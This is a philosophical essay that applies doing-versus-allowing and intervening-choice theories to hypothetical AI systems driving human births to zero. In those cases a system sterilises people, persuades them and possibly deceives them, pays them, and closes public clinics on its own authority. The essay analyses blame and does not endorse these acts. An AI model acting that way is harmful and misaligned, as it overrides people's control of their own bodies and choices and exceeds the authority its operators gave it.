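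In Persuasion, the system speaks, people come to believe that they should not have children, and they decide against it. Those are positive facts. The next link, that they conceive no children, is negative. Whether it is substantial depends on whether childlessness is contrary to normal presuppositions, which changes over time in these cases. Blair's main objection to Woollard therefore has some force here. He imagines a war in which both sides regularly use bombs that remove the oxygen from the air, so that suffocation no longer surprises anyone. On Woollard's test, someone who drops such a bomb would then only allow the deaths, which cannot be right. The same flaw would benefit the Companions firm. When it sold its first companions, a childless customer was unusual, so the firm brought about her childlessness. Once half the city was childless, the firm would only be allowing the childlessness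 of later customers.

None of these philosophers discussed the cases in the table, so all the verdicts in it are the writer's own application of their tests.

| Test | Sterilant | Persuasion | Companions | Payment | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent agent | Doing | Doing | Doing, unless a rival was ready | Doing | Allowing |
| Most ways of behaving | Doing | Doing | Doing, unless a rival was ready | Doing | Allowing |
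| Foot's four relations | Doing | Open | Open | Open | Allowing |
| Most direct contribution | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing | Allowing |
| Substantial facts | Doing | Open | Open | Open | Allowing |

### Does a choice continue the sequence?

The open verdicts all arise because we can start the sequence at different points. In Payment, we could start with the system's offer, which leads to a couple's decision and then to their not having a child. On this description, the system initiated the sequence. Or we could start with the decision and treat the offer as part of the background. The system then has none of Foot's four relations to the sequence. It did not start the sequence, keep it going or remove a barrier to it, and it did more than fail to intervene.

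Foot recognised a related difficulty. She mentioned sequences that would have run out harmlessly "but for something that somebody did", and thought her idea of agency could remain indefinite where our moral judgements are uncertain. Woollard's chain of facts doesn't remove the difficulty either. A decision is a positive fact, so on a literal reading it continues the chain like any other event. Someone who truthfully tells a man where his enemy lives would then count as doing the killing that follows, and most people would want to know more before agreeing.

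Blair discusses a case from Woollard's book in which another person's choice does intervene. A woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her car. A thief steals it, cannot stop on a steep hill, and dies. Blair thinks that she has done harm, although the thief chose to take the car. In his variation, thieves know that cars in the neighbourhood may have no brakes and steal them anyway. He thinks that she still does harm, but this is less obvious. A thief who knows about the brakes has a much larger share in his own death than one who doesn't, and many people would say that she let him take the risk. If they are right, what the chooser knew affects whether she did or allowed harm, and the honest terms in Payment would count in the system's favour.

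Foot and Bennett disagreed about almost everything else here, but neither thought that an intermediary automatically excuses anyone. Foot granted that a person who arranges a death is not, strictly, the killer, but she saw no moral difference between the two. Bennett doubted that anyone would defend the plea "I merely hired someone to kill her". In Payment, the system also pays people to bring about its goal, but the case differs because a couple who accept money to remain childless are deciding about their own lives and wrong nobody, whereas a hired killer wrongs a third person. The would-be grandparents lose something, but they had no right to grandchildren.

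### Owning a body and a life

These classifications would matter much less if doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it. Quinn's argument that it is harder starts from the claim that rights to help cannot coherently take priority over rights against interference. If they did, we should kill two people when that would save one. But the two would then be in danger of death, so they would also have rights to help, which together would outweigh the one person's right. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, a companion survey by Woollard, notes that other philosophers have criticised this step in his argument.

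Suppose that the two kinds of right are equally strong. A man blocking a rescuer's road would then have a say over whether the rescuer may run him over only if he stood to lose more than others stood to gain. But in that case, comparing the losses and gains would already protect him, so his say would add nothing. This is why Quinn claims that the man's body would belong to the community unless rights against interference are stronger.

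Howard-Snyder objected that this does not explain why those particular rights should be stronger, since we could also give people some authority over themselves by favouring rights that concern the upper half of the body over those that concern the lower half. Woollard answers that ownership requires protection against two kinds of imposition. A car is not really mine if other people may take it apart whenever they need to, or if I have to check whether anyone needs it more before I drive to work. A constraint against doing harm protects against the first kind, and a permission to allow harm protects against the second.

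By her argument, the Sterilant system was wrong because it altered people's bodies against their will. The same argument supports people's freedom to choose not to have children. A duty to have children to keep humanity going would put people's bodies at the service of others for years, which is a far greater imposition than having to lend a car. So a couple may be free to remain childless and let humanity die out, even if nobody is free to make them do so.

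The argument is much less useful to a critic of Payment. Woollard opposes imposition against someone's will. Applying this to euthanasia, she concludes that a doctor who ends a patient's life for the patient's sake and at his wish imposes nothing on him. If people in Payment accept the money willingly, the system imposes nothing on them either, even if it brings about their childlessness. In Persuasion, the critic would have to argue that the system intruded on people's minds, and an honest argument does not seem to be an intrusion. Calling these cases "doing" would therefore not be enough to make them as hard to justify as Sterilant.

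The permission to allow harm also has limits. According to Blair, Woollard thinks that we must save a drowning child even if it requires a significant sacrifice, provided that such emergencies are rare. By her reasoning, the machine in Bystander could have less of an excuse than a person would, because the permission exists to protect what belongs to the agent, and an AI system may own nothing, not even the computers it runs on. Its operator might object to the use of those computers, but that objection would be weak if a few hours of computing could save the species.

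### Judging by the result and the cost

Bennett denied that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally in itself. He argued that when someone's conduct leads to disaster, they are not less to blame merely because most of their alternatives would have led to it too. From this he concluded that letting someone die is in itself no better than killing them. In his argument, letting someone die is no better than having the death occur because of something you did not do, which is no better than having it occur because of something you did, which is no better than killing.

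He attributed the contrary intuition to the fact that it is usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone. An order to stay out of Liechtenstein is usually easier to obey than an order to stay in it, because it leaves you the rest of the world. Similarly, a ban on killing leaves us nearly all our options, whereas a requirement to save someone may leave only a few, all of them unpleasant. On his account, we blame killers more because they could usually have avoided the death more easily.

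Bennett's view could change the ranking of the cases a great deal. If one message from the system in Bystander would have revived the birth rate, its silence might be worse than the sales in Companions, which the firm could have stopped only by closing its business. The system in Payment would have very little excuse, since it could have avoided the result by keeping its money. Bennett accepted that people may give extra weight to their own interests and to the projects that shape their lives, but he applied this to doing harm as well as to allowing it. Thoreau wrote that he would probably not give up his calling to save the universe from annihilation. Bennett remarked that Thoreau should then also refuse to give it up if it were destroying the universe. A founder who had devoted her life to building companions would have as much excuse for selling them as for declining to rescue the birth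 rate.

Differences in how hard a harm is to avoid explain many cases well, but not Kamm's contrast between running over one person to save five and leaving one to drown to save five. The number of deaths is the same, and neither death need be harder to avoid than the other. Bennett answered such pairs with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Many people accept killing the one in that case, so he thought that something besides the difference between doing and allowing must explain why they object in others. Foot replied that diverting a fatal sequence is a special case because it does not start a new one. Woollard adds that even Bennett's version of the distinction may matter morally, because a requirement to move your body in one specific way restricts your freedom more than a requirement to avoid one specific movement.

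Howard-Snyder's view ended up closer to Bennett's. She thought "doing and allowing" covers several overlapping distinctions, and that nobody had given a decisive reason to think any of them matters morally. She admitted that this conflicts with strong intuitions, which she could only partly explain away.

Extinction is a poor case for settling the dispute because the loss of every future generation could mask a moral difference between doing and allowing harm. Richard Trammell illustrated this kind of masking with two wines that both contain green persimmon juice. Being unable to tell them apart does not show that the wines are the same.

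Consequentialists agree with Bennett that the distinction doesn't matter morally in itself. They would give the competitor in Companions more weight than Howard-Snyder did, since withdrawing a product achieves little if an identical one replaces it the same week. They also need to know whether a world without people is worse than one with them. If Benatar is right that coming into existence is always a harm, a consequentialist might have to approve of what the system in Sterilant did. Quinn and Woollard can condemn the system without settling that question, because it made a decision about people's bodies that was theirs to make.

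## Removing the supports that keep births going

In Withdrawal, the operator stops paying nursery staff and closes its fertility clinics, without using force on anyone. People who had relied on these services then do not have children. Whether this counts as doing or allowing harm depends on how we classify the removal of a barrier, which philosophers have debated using a few standard examples.

### The net, the transfer, the respirator and the trapdoor

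In one of Jeff McMahan's cases, someone jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts up a net that stands by itself, then runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. In another, a man has given his accountant power of attorney. Because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a poor and distant village. The man phones and tells him not to.

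The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses these cases alongside two others. In Samuel Rickless's hospital case, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it, and the doctor disconnects the first patient to save the five. In a case from Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow, an innocent man is standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor.

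Each agent's action removes something that was preventing a person's death. But the enemy and the hangman seem to kill, while the doctor and the man on the phone seem only to let people die. A theory has to explain this difference or show why it is only apparent.

### Four positions

Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the death results from something the agent did. Jonathan Schaffer's work on causation gives this view some support. He argued that the trigger of many guns works essentially by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks a gunman merely allows his victim to die. But the view also implies that the man who phones his accountant kills the villagers, although he only keeps his own money.

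Foot and Rickless count these removals as allowing harm, because the fall or the illness was already under way and the agent only stopped holding it back. Rickless thinks the enemy's malice misleads us about the net. If the firefighter moves it to catch five other people, she seems to let the first person die, and Rickless would say the same of a passer-by who moved it for that reason. But he counts pulling the gallows lever as doing harm, because nothing was threatening the man until then and pulling it started a harmful sequence. The same reasoning would apply to firing a gun, because a bullet in the chamber is not yet on its way to anybody.

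McMahan and Woollard hold that some removals are doings and others are allowings. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan looked for the factual criteria behind our use of "killing" and "letting die" in cases like these. He asked whether the person who removes the protection also provided it, whether it sustains itself or needs more from that person, and whether it is already in operation. Someone who removes a protection merely allows the harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him or is not yet working. Otherwise he does harm. By these criteria, withholding the money for the village merely allows harm, because the money was the man's own and had not yet left his account. Removing the net does harm, because the net was someone else's, stood up by itself and was already in place beneath a falling person.

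Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, argues that whether removing a barrier counts as doing or allowing harm depends on who has a claim to the barrier. She describes a boulder rolling towards Victor, who cannot get out of its path. A parked car would stop it, but Bob drives the car away and the boulder crushes Victor. On her view, Bob has done harm if the car was Victor's, but has only allowed it if the car was Bob's own. She argues that we normally expect others to leave our property alone while we are using it, so the absence of Victor's car is unusual enough to be a link in the chain leading to his death.

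The difference affects what Bob may do. Suppose a snake has bitten him and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once. Woollard thinks he may take his own car and leave Victor exposed, but may not take Victor's. But she doesn't think driving his own car away is morally the same as standing by, because she thinks the difference between action and inaction also matters.

Several other philosophers put the removal of barriers in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is normally no worse than allowing harm, but is worse if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying people resources and thinks it differs morally from both doing and allowing. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm.

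On Barry and Øverland's account, someone does harm if one of her actions is relevant to it and a complete causal process runs from that action to the victim. When Sue pushes a cart down a hill into Bill, her push transfers energy to the cart and then to him. She also does harm if she pulls out a rock that is holding a cart still at the top of the hill, because that releases energy stored in the cart. But if the cart is already rolling when she takes a rock out of its path, no complete process runs from her to Bill, and she only enables his injury. Barry and Øverland think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

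Woollard objects that energy alone cannot explain the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because a registrar declaring a couple married, an online bank transfer and the passing of a law can all be links in an unbroken sequence. Barry and Øverland deliberately left such cases aside, so their account is of limited help here. An operator that ends a childcare contract and a system that buys up a city's housing both act entirely through links of this kind.

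### How people judge carts and rocks

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, report three online experiments, each with 240 participants from the United States. Each participant read one of eight stories in which a cart injures a man named Tom, with 30 people per story. Depending on the story, John pushes the cart, removes a rock that would have stopped it, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, or fails to put a rock in the cart's way. Each of these four cases had two versions. In one, John knew that Tom would be injured and could have avoided this with little sacrifice. In the other, he did not know and nobody could have expected him to.

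In the first experiment, participants chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | Doing (two options) | Doing (three options) | Allowing (three options) | Enabling (three options) | Should compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart, knowing | 83% | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.17 |
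| Pushes the cart, not knowing | 57% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Removes the rock, knowing | 63% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes the rock, not knowing | 20% | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, knowing | 60% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, not knowing | 40% | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Stands by, knowing | 10% | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stands by, not knowing | 7% | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.63 |

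When participants had only two options, they were much more divided about removing the rock than about standing by. When they had three, they most often chose "enabling" both for removing the rock and for blocking the escape. Barry and colleagues conclude that researchers should replace the twofold distinction with a threefold one.

The results support that conclusion less firmly than the overall pattern suggests. When John knowingly removed the rock, "enabling" received only one more answer than "doing", out of 30. More than half the participants also said John was enabling harm when he unknowingly pushed the cart himself, a case that philosophers all class as doing harm. Some participants may have chosen the milder word because they did not want to blame him.

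The answers about compensation are more useful for Withdrawal. Participants thought that someone who knowingly removed the rock owed Tom nearly as much as someone who knowingly pushed the cart, but that someone who removed it unknowingly owed no more than a bystander. People might therefore expect an operator that foresaw the end of births to compensate would-be parents generously, and expect little from one that could not have foreseen it. This extrapolates from stories in which a cart injures one man and nobody's decision comes between John's action and the harm.

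Experiments like these can show how people use the words and what they expect of the agents. They are evidence against the claim that ordinary morality treats removing a barrier exactly like standing by, but they can't show that ordinary morality is right. John's culpability also affected the classifications, much as moral disapproval did in Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiments, so the classifications aren't independent evidence that an operator is to blame.

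### Who supplied the childcare

Under McMahan's questions, Withdrawal fairly clearly counts as allowing harm, because the operator provided the services itself and had to keep paying for wages, rent and drugs every month. Those two facts are enough even though the services were already running.

Suppose instead that the operator had put its nurseries and clinics into a trust with enough money to run indefinitely, and later dissolved the trust. The protection would have been self-sustaining, so the verdict would depend on whether it was already operating. It was already helping a woman halfway through fertility treatment, so the operator does her harm. It arguably wasn't yet helping a 19-year-old who meant to use the clinic at 35, so the operator only allows her childlessness. This contrast seems too sharp, since the younger woman may have planned her education and career around the clinic.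 The future of the species also depends more on people her age than on current patients.

People's reliance on a protection may matter more than whether it is already working. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it when people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. An operator that had advertised its services as permanent and then closed them overnight would have more to justify than one that gave ten years' notice, even though McMahan's questions would have the same answers in both cases.

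If the services were public, it would matter who closed them. Suppose a city paid for the nurseries and clinics from taxes, and an AI system contracted to run them shut them down on its own authority. The system did not provide the services, so it does harm, like the enemy who took the firefighter's net. If the city council had voted for the closure, the system would be withdrawing the city's own aid on the city's behalf. McMahan accepts that one agent can act for another, which is how he explains why it doesn't matter which firefighter moves the net to catch five people. On his view, then, the authorised closure would probably count as allowing harm.

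Woollard's approach could give a different verdict on the same vote. The parents had been paying for the services through their taxes, so they might have a claim to them that doesn't rest on need, like Victor's claim to his car. The strength of that claim would depend on the scheme. Parents who had paid into an insurance fund for fertility treatment would have a stronger claim than parents whose nursery depended on a grant that the council renewed every year.

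### A norm or a need that nobody supplied

Many of the supports that kept births up, such as people's economic need for children and their neighbours' expectation that they would have several, were never services that anyone provided. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) traces the long decline in fertility to two broad developments. The first was the move from farming to industry, during which large families brought fewer economic benefits, more children survived infancy, and parents spent more on each child. The second was the spread of contraception and new ideas about family size.

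Suppose that an AI system removes what is left of both supports, the need for children and the norm of having them. It grows the food and looks after the old so well that nobody needs children for labour or security, and its stories make childlessness seem normal. The system provided neither support. If the supports count as barriers, McMahan's test implies that the system does harm by removing them. But the test would then also imply that whoever introduced old-age pensions did harm, and it is hard to believe that they harmed humanity in the way the enemy harmed the jumper.

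Woollard's question about claims avoids this result. A pension takes nothing that belongs to a woman who would otherwise have had six children for fear of starving at seventy, and a childless man loses nothing of his when his neighbours stop shaming him. If births fall as a result, whoever introduced the pension has at most allowed the fall. A critic would have a better case if the system broke up something people had built and wanted to keep, such as an arrangement between families on a street to take turns minding each other's children.

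Philosophers disagree about removing barriers that nobody owns, even in simple cases. Barry and Øverland imagine someone who moves a rock to protect his own limb from a runaway cart, and so clears the way for a second cart to kill an innocent person. They think this is plainly impermissible, but Woollard does not.

### Were births already heading to zero?

The jumper was already falling and the patient was already dying, and the net and the respirator were holding those processes back. No such process had begun for the man on the gallows, who was standing still. Which of them humanity resembles depends on where births were heading before the shaper did anything.

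The prior process has to be a fall in births that would have reached zero without the shaper, not just ordinary mortality. A defender of the shaper might say that mortality is enough, because everybody dies and each new generation only postpones humanity's end. Anything that supports births would then be holding back extinction, and someone who removed it would merely let extinction happen. But this argument proves too much, because it implies that the system in Sterilant also only removed a barrier, and on Foot's view it would then have allowed extinction rather than brought it about. Nor do we reason this way about individual deaths. Anyone's body will fail within minutes without oxygen, but nobody says that a strangler merely lets this process run its course.

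The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the current edition, estimates world fertility at 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. Fertility was below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, which had 68% of the world's people, and below 1 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine. The UN projects a world average of 2.1 in 2050 and 1.8 in 2100, with a 95% chance that the 2100 figure will be between 1.6 and 2.2. It considers a return to 2.1 within thirty years very unlikely in countries where fertility is now very low.

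The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who think humanity is probably already below replacement, expect a faster decline. According to IntelliNews, they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects it to rise to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, adds that they found a downward trend in 219 countries and areas, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them. A shaper could cite this as evidence that births were already falling everywhere.

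Births were not on their way to zero, though. At 1.8 births per woman, with replacement at 2.1, each generation would be about 14% smaller than the one before. At that rate, eight billion people would take about 148 generations to fall to one, or roughly 4,400 years at thirty years per generation. Nobody knows whether fertility would stay that low for so long. The UN calls future trends in countries below replacement highly uncertain because there are few historical examples.

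A shaper that ended births within a few decades could not blame the result on this decline. It would be like the hangman, or like Sue when she pulls out the rock that was holding a cart still. On Rickless's view, it would initiate a harmful sequence and so do harm, even though he classes removing barriers as allowing harm.

Withdrawing support can count as either doing or allowing harm, depending on what happened before the operator arrived. Suppose a pollutant the operator was not responsible for had been making people infertile, and births would have reached zero without the operator's clinics. Closing the clinics would be allowing harm, because it would let the pollutant take effect, as disconnecting the respirator lets the illness take effect.

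Now suppose that women had 1.8 children on average before the operator began its services. Those free services raised the figure to 2.1 but drove independent nurseries and clinics out of business. When the operator stops, nothing replaces it, and births fall to zero. If they had only fallen back to 1.8, people would just have lost the operator's help. The further fall to zero is harder to describe as withdrawn aid, because people did not need the operator until it made them dependent on it.

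McMahan's test can overlook whether there was a prior process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may class a hanging as merely allowing harm if the hangman owns the trapdoor, since his own resources are then holding the man up. An operator that owned the last nurseries in the country could defend closing them in the same way. It therefore makes sense to ask whether there was a prior process before asking who provided the barrier.

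The case of a village baker tests this argument. His neighbours stop baking because his bread is better, and then he retires. He hasn't harmed them. If he had, anyone whose work others came to depend on could never stop without doing harm. But his neighbours can go back to baking. The operator resembles the baker if other people could reopen nurseries within a year or two. It is more like the hangman if it bought the independent clinics in order to close them and nobody is left who knows how to run one.

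Whether the operator did or allowed harm may also differ between couples. If a couple were infertile before any clinic existed, the operator allowed a condition they already had to take its course. A couple who could have had children before the operator displaced the local nurseries have a better case for saying that the operator did them harm.

### Buying up the houses

The system in Price never supplied anyone with a home, so it has no aid to withdraw. Its purchases look more like the rock that John puts down to block Tom's escape. But Tom was already in the path of a cart, whereas couples in Price were not already on course to be childless when the buying started. They lack a resource, so Hall's account of denying resources fits better than talk of barriers.

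Hall gives three arguments for treating such denials separately. He thinks earlier accounts failed to show that denying someone a resource has anything important in common with failing to act. He also thinks the morality of a denial depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which isn't true of standard cases of doing and allowing harm. For example, pushing a cart into Bill is wrong whoever owns the cart. Finally, he holds that constraints against standard harms rest on personal rights that people have before any political system exists, whereas the rules about denying resources do not.

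If the system has a right to the houses, its refusal to sell is like the refusal of the man who withholds his income from the villagers. If couples have a right to them, the refusal is more like Bob taking Victor's car. One defence of the system is that it bought everything lawfully from willing owners. This defence is strong against the owners who sold, since they gave up their claims for a price they accepted. It is weaker against any tenants the system forced out whose leases gave them a right to stay.

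The hardest complaint to assess comes from couples who never owned a home and so never sold one. They need a house, but in Woollard's view need alone does not give them the kind of claim that Victor has to his car. She makes a similar point about trade agreements that are bad for poor countries. Whether rich countries contribute to poverty by negotiating them depends on what claims each side has to whatever was protecting the poor, as well as on whether the rich countries acted. Their conduct is close to doing harm if the poor have a claim that doesn't rest on need, and closer to allowing harm if the claim belongs to the rich countries.

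Hall's argument about political systems gives these couples a possible answer. If rights to resources depend on political arrangements, the lawfulness of the system's purchases does not settle whether the law should have allowed them. Rules that work tolerably when thousands of landlords compete may be indefensible when one buyer owns nearly every home. A legislature could cap the number of houses anyone may own, or give tenants a right to buy. If the system then kept its houses from people legally entitled to them, it would be denying them something that was theirs.

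Until the law changes, the system can rely on its legal title, though philosophers who favour a third category disagree about how far that protects it. Hanser holds that an owner who withholds its own resources normally does nothing worse than allow harm. Barry and Øverland expect someone who enables harm to make greater sacrifices than a bystander would. If they extended that to purchases, the system would have to give up a good deal to make room for families, and it would lose very little by releasing a few thousand houses. Its defender can also point out that families have raised children in single rented rooms for much of history, and that the couples in Price chose not to.

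## When a free choice stands between the shaper and the outcome

Every shaper except the one in Sterilant can offer some version of the defence that people chose freely. The couples in Price could still have raised a child in one rented room, and nobody made the couples in Payment sign. The defence is strongest in Persuasion, where the climate system gave people reasons, which they understood and considered before making a decision that was theirs alone to make. Holding the system responsible for that decision seems to treat them as equipment it was operating. According to this defence, if we respect their choice, we must also accept that they are responsible for the result.

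A critic can't simply dismiss this, because the critic's case against Sterilant relies on the same idea, that people's bodies and lives belong to them. It would be strange if a woman had full authority over whether to have children but somebody else was responsible for what she decided.

### The autonomy doctrine

Lawyers have worked out this defence in detail as the autonomy doctrine, under which another person's free, informed and deliberate act breaks the causal link between what someone did earlier and the result. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the doctrine its classic statement in *Causation in the Law*. Antje du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, quotes their view that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, as long as the second person means to exploit the situation and the two are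 not working together.

Glanville Williams built on their work in *Finis for Novus Actus?* (1989). He required the newcomer to be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what he was doing, and not acting under pressure that the first person had created. His claim was about who should answer for the result, and he did not deny that human behaviour has causes.

The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. Simon Kennedy supplied heroin to a man who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, but the House of Lords quashed it in 2007. The Lords considered when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes the drug. Their answer, quoted in a later judgment on The National Archives website, was "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never."

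Du Bois-Pedain finds it odd to treat a man craving his next dose as a model of free and deliberate action. A couple who take a week to read the contract in Payment choose more freely and deliberately than he does, and more so than most people who come before a criminal court.

In the United States, Sanford Kadish did much to explain why criminal law takes this form. In *Reckless Complicity* (1997), he asks why a father who lends his car to a reckless son seems less culpable than the son when someone dies. He concludes that we see human actions as causing other events but not as caused by anything else. He rejects the explanation that the father's act was less likely to end in a death because the son also had to drive badly. He compares the father to a man who drives over a mountain road in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, and who kills someone only because rain falls and freezes and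 a hitchhiker is standing at the roadside. Those conditions also made the death less likely, but nobody thinks the driver is less culpable because of them.

Kadish admitted he did not find this convincing "on a rational level", and suspected that evolution had something to do with it. He also traced the law's attitude to a related ethic of individualism, on which people should be free to act within the law without worrying about the wrongs others might then commit, although he called this ethic "normatively problematic". The ethic is still a serious reason to protect a novelist whose gloomy book puts readers off parenthood, but a much weaker reason to protect a system that works out what each reader will do and writes accordingly.

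### Gewirth and the missing intervener

The philosopher Alan Gewirth put the defence in moral terms, using a case in which terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse, and that the terrorists alone would then be responsible for the deaths in the city. He relied on the principle of the intervening action, which *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (Pomona College, 2022) quotes. Under this principle, a person is not responsible for a harm if a second person's action comes between the first person's action and the harm, provided that the second person knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or produces it recklessly. Gewirth's reason was that the second action is the more direct cause and is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

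Those conditions fit the terrorists, but they don't fit anyone in Payment. A couple who take the money intend to live comfortably without children, not to end humanity. It would be harsh to call them reckless about extinction, since their decision makes almost no difference to whether it happens. Nor is any couple's decision sufficient for it. So even if Gewirth's principle relieves the system of responsibility for any one couple's childlessness, it doesn't relieve the system of responsibility for the combined result of all the couples' decisions.

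A defender could reply that the choosers together are the intervener. But they signed separate contracts and made no joint decision, and perhaps only the system tracked the total. The reply is a little stronger in the case of persuasion, because some of the people persuaded may come to want humanity to end, though each of them still controls only their own contribution.

### Bribes and advice, threats and lies

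Hart and Honoré thought that another person's decision breaks the causal link only in some cases. Williams quotes them as holding that an instigator causes someone else's crime only if he uses "threats, lies or authority". On their view, if he offers a bribe or gives disinterested advice, the other person only acts in consequence of what he did. Williams thought it clearer to say that the instigator may in fact cause the crime either way, but that the law should treat his words as a cause only if he used threats, lies or authority.

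On this division, Payment is a bribe, or at least an offer of money, so the system gives people an occasion for remaining childless without causing them to. Companions falls in the same category if the firm advertises honestly. Persuasion is harder to place. If the climate system only argues, it resembles an adviser, but Hart and Honoré wrote of *disinterested* advice, and this system has a strong stake in getting a particular answer. If it invented even one statistic, the case would become one of lying. The system's authority is also a problem, because people who had spent years doing whatever it recommended about their health and money might take its view on children as an instruction.

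It makes sense to separate lies from bribes, because a lie takes away information that the chooser needs, whereas an honest offer gives her another real reason to consider. A couple in Payment therefore choose more freely than a deceived couple, but this doesn't yet show that the payer is less responsible for what they choose.

In *Complicity and Causality*, John Gardner (2007) considers someone who pays a hitman to kill an enemy. He sees the killing as a straightforward consequence of the payment. The hitman is still a responsible agent, because the payment worked only by giving him a reason to act. Gardner thinks the customer is still not the killer, because killing is one of many things a person cannot do through someone else's doing it. But if a wrong consisted simply in acting with fatal consequences, anyone who got someone else to commit it would commit it too.

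Nobody can remain childless on another person's behalf, either. In Payment, therefore, each couple forgoes children, and the system does not. But "bringing births to an end" describes a consequence, and nothing in John Gardner's argument prevents that description from applying to the system.

### Two ways to kill Mouzone

In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg (2023) argues directly against the defence and compares two cases with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*.

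In *Lone Killer*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He aims a handgun at him and pulls the trigger, knowing there is a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die, and Mouzone dies.

In *Testimony*, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, but Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth to get Mouzone killed, knowing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he acts on it and kills Mouzone.

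Under the autonomy doctrine, Stringer is not liable for the death in Testimony, since he told the truth to a sane adult who made his own decision. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing as he is in Lone Killer.

Blomberg's argument starts from how little anyone directly controls. Stringer controls only the movement of his finger in one case and of his lips and tongue in the other. Once he has fired, he no longer controls what happens, and a passing bird could stop the bullet. If he is responsible for Mouzone's death even in Lone Killer, his responsibility must extend from the movement to its result. Blomberg proposes that responsibility extends to an outcome if the agent's action caused it and the agent intended and foresaw that the action would cause it in roughly the way it did. Blame extends in the same way when the intended outcome is part of what made the action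 blameworthy. Stringer meets these conditions in both cases, and they do not depend on whether a bullet or a person comes between his action and the death.

Blomberg assumes that people can be responsible for results as well as for what they directly control. Some philosophers reject this, because results depend partly on luck. Rejecting it would not help the shaper much, because Stringer would then be responsible only for trying to bring about a death, and he tried in both cases.

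### What the argument requires

An agent's responsibility can extend beyond his original action only if he is responsible for that action. According to Blomberg, it is enough that the agent controls the action, knows what he is doing, understands its moral significance, can feel moral emotions such as guilt and indignation, and did not get his motives from manipulation that bypassed his reasoning. To be blameworthy, he must also have acted wrongly and shown ill will or a lack of concern. Blomberg limits his argument to agents who intend the result and act to bring it about, leaving omissions aside. He thinks reckless or negligent agents are probably blameworthy, but less than fully.

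The climate system in Persuasion acts, intends the result and foresees it. It could foresee the result far better than Stringer could, since he has a one in five chance of achieving nothing. If each of a million couples independently had a 0.8 chance of being persuaded, the system could expect to persuade 800,000 of them, and it would almost certainly be right to within 2,000. A free choice looks like the start of a new causal chain largely because individuals are unpredictable, and that unpredictability nearly disappears in the total for a large group.

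That would still leave about 200,000 couples having children. To reach zero, the system would have to keep going back to people who had already rejected its case. An honest argument is least likely to work on them, so the system would have the strongest incentive to deceive them or wear them down. A defence based on free choice is therefore weakest for the decisions that complete the extinction.

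The system may also fail Blomberg's conditions because it doesn't understand why ending births matters and can't feel guilt. His argument then doesn't settle whether the system is responsible, because the conditions are sufficient and he doesn't claim that all of them are necessary. The system's designers can feel guilt, but they never intended the result. Perhaps nobody is fully to blame, but that wouldn't make the choosers responsible by default, just as the victims of a flood don't become responsible for it because nobody else is.

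### Four objections

Some philosophers hold that nothing outside a person can cause a free action, so Stringer cannot have caused Omar's. Blomberg replies that this would leave it unexplained why we ask strangers for directions. He also compares the case to one in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. Omar can decide whether Stringer's act leads to a death, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison still kills Mouzone. Likewise, what Stringer told Omar can still be a cause of what Omar did, even though Omar was free to ignore it.

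Another objection is that people are less directly responsible for the actions of others than for their own, just as a drunk driver is less directly responsible for a crash than for getting drunk. Blomberg thinks the example is misleading because the typical drunk driver is reckless but does not want to hurt anyone. If a man got drunk to lose control and kill pedestrians, he would be as directly responsible for their deaths as for getting drunk.

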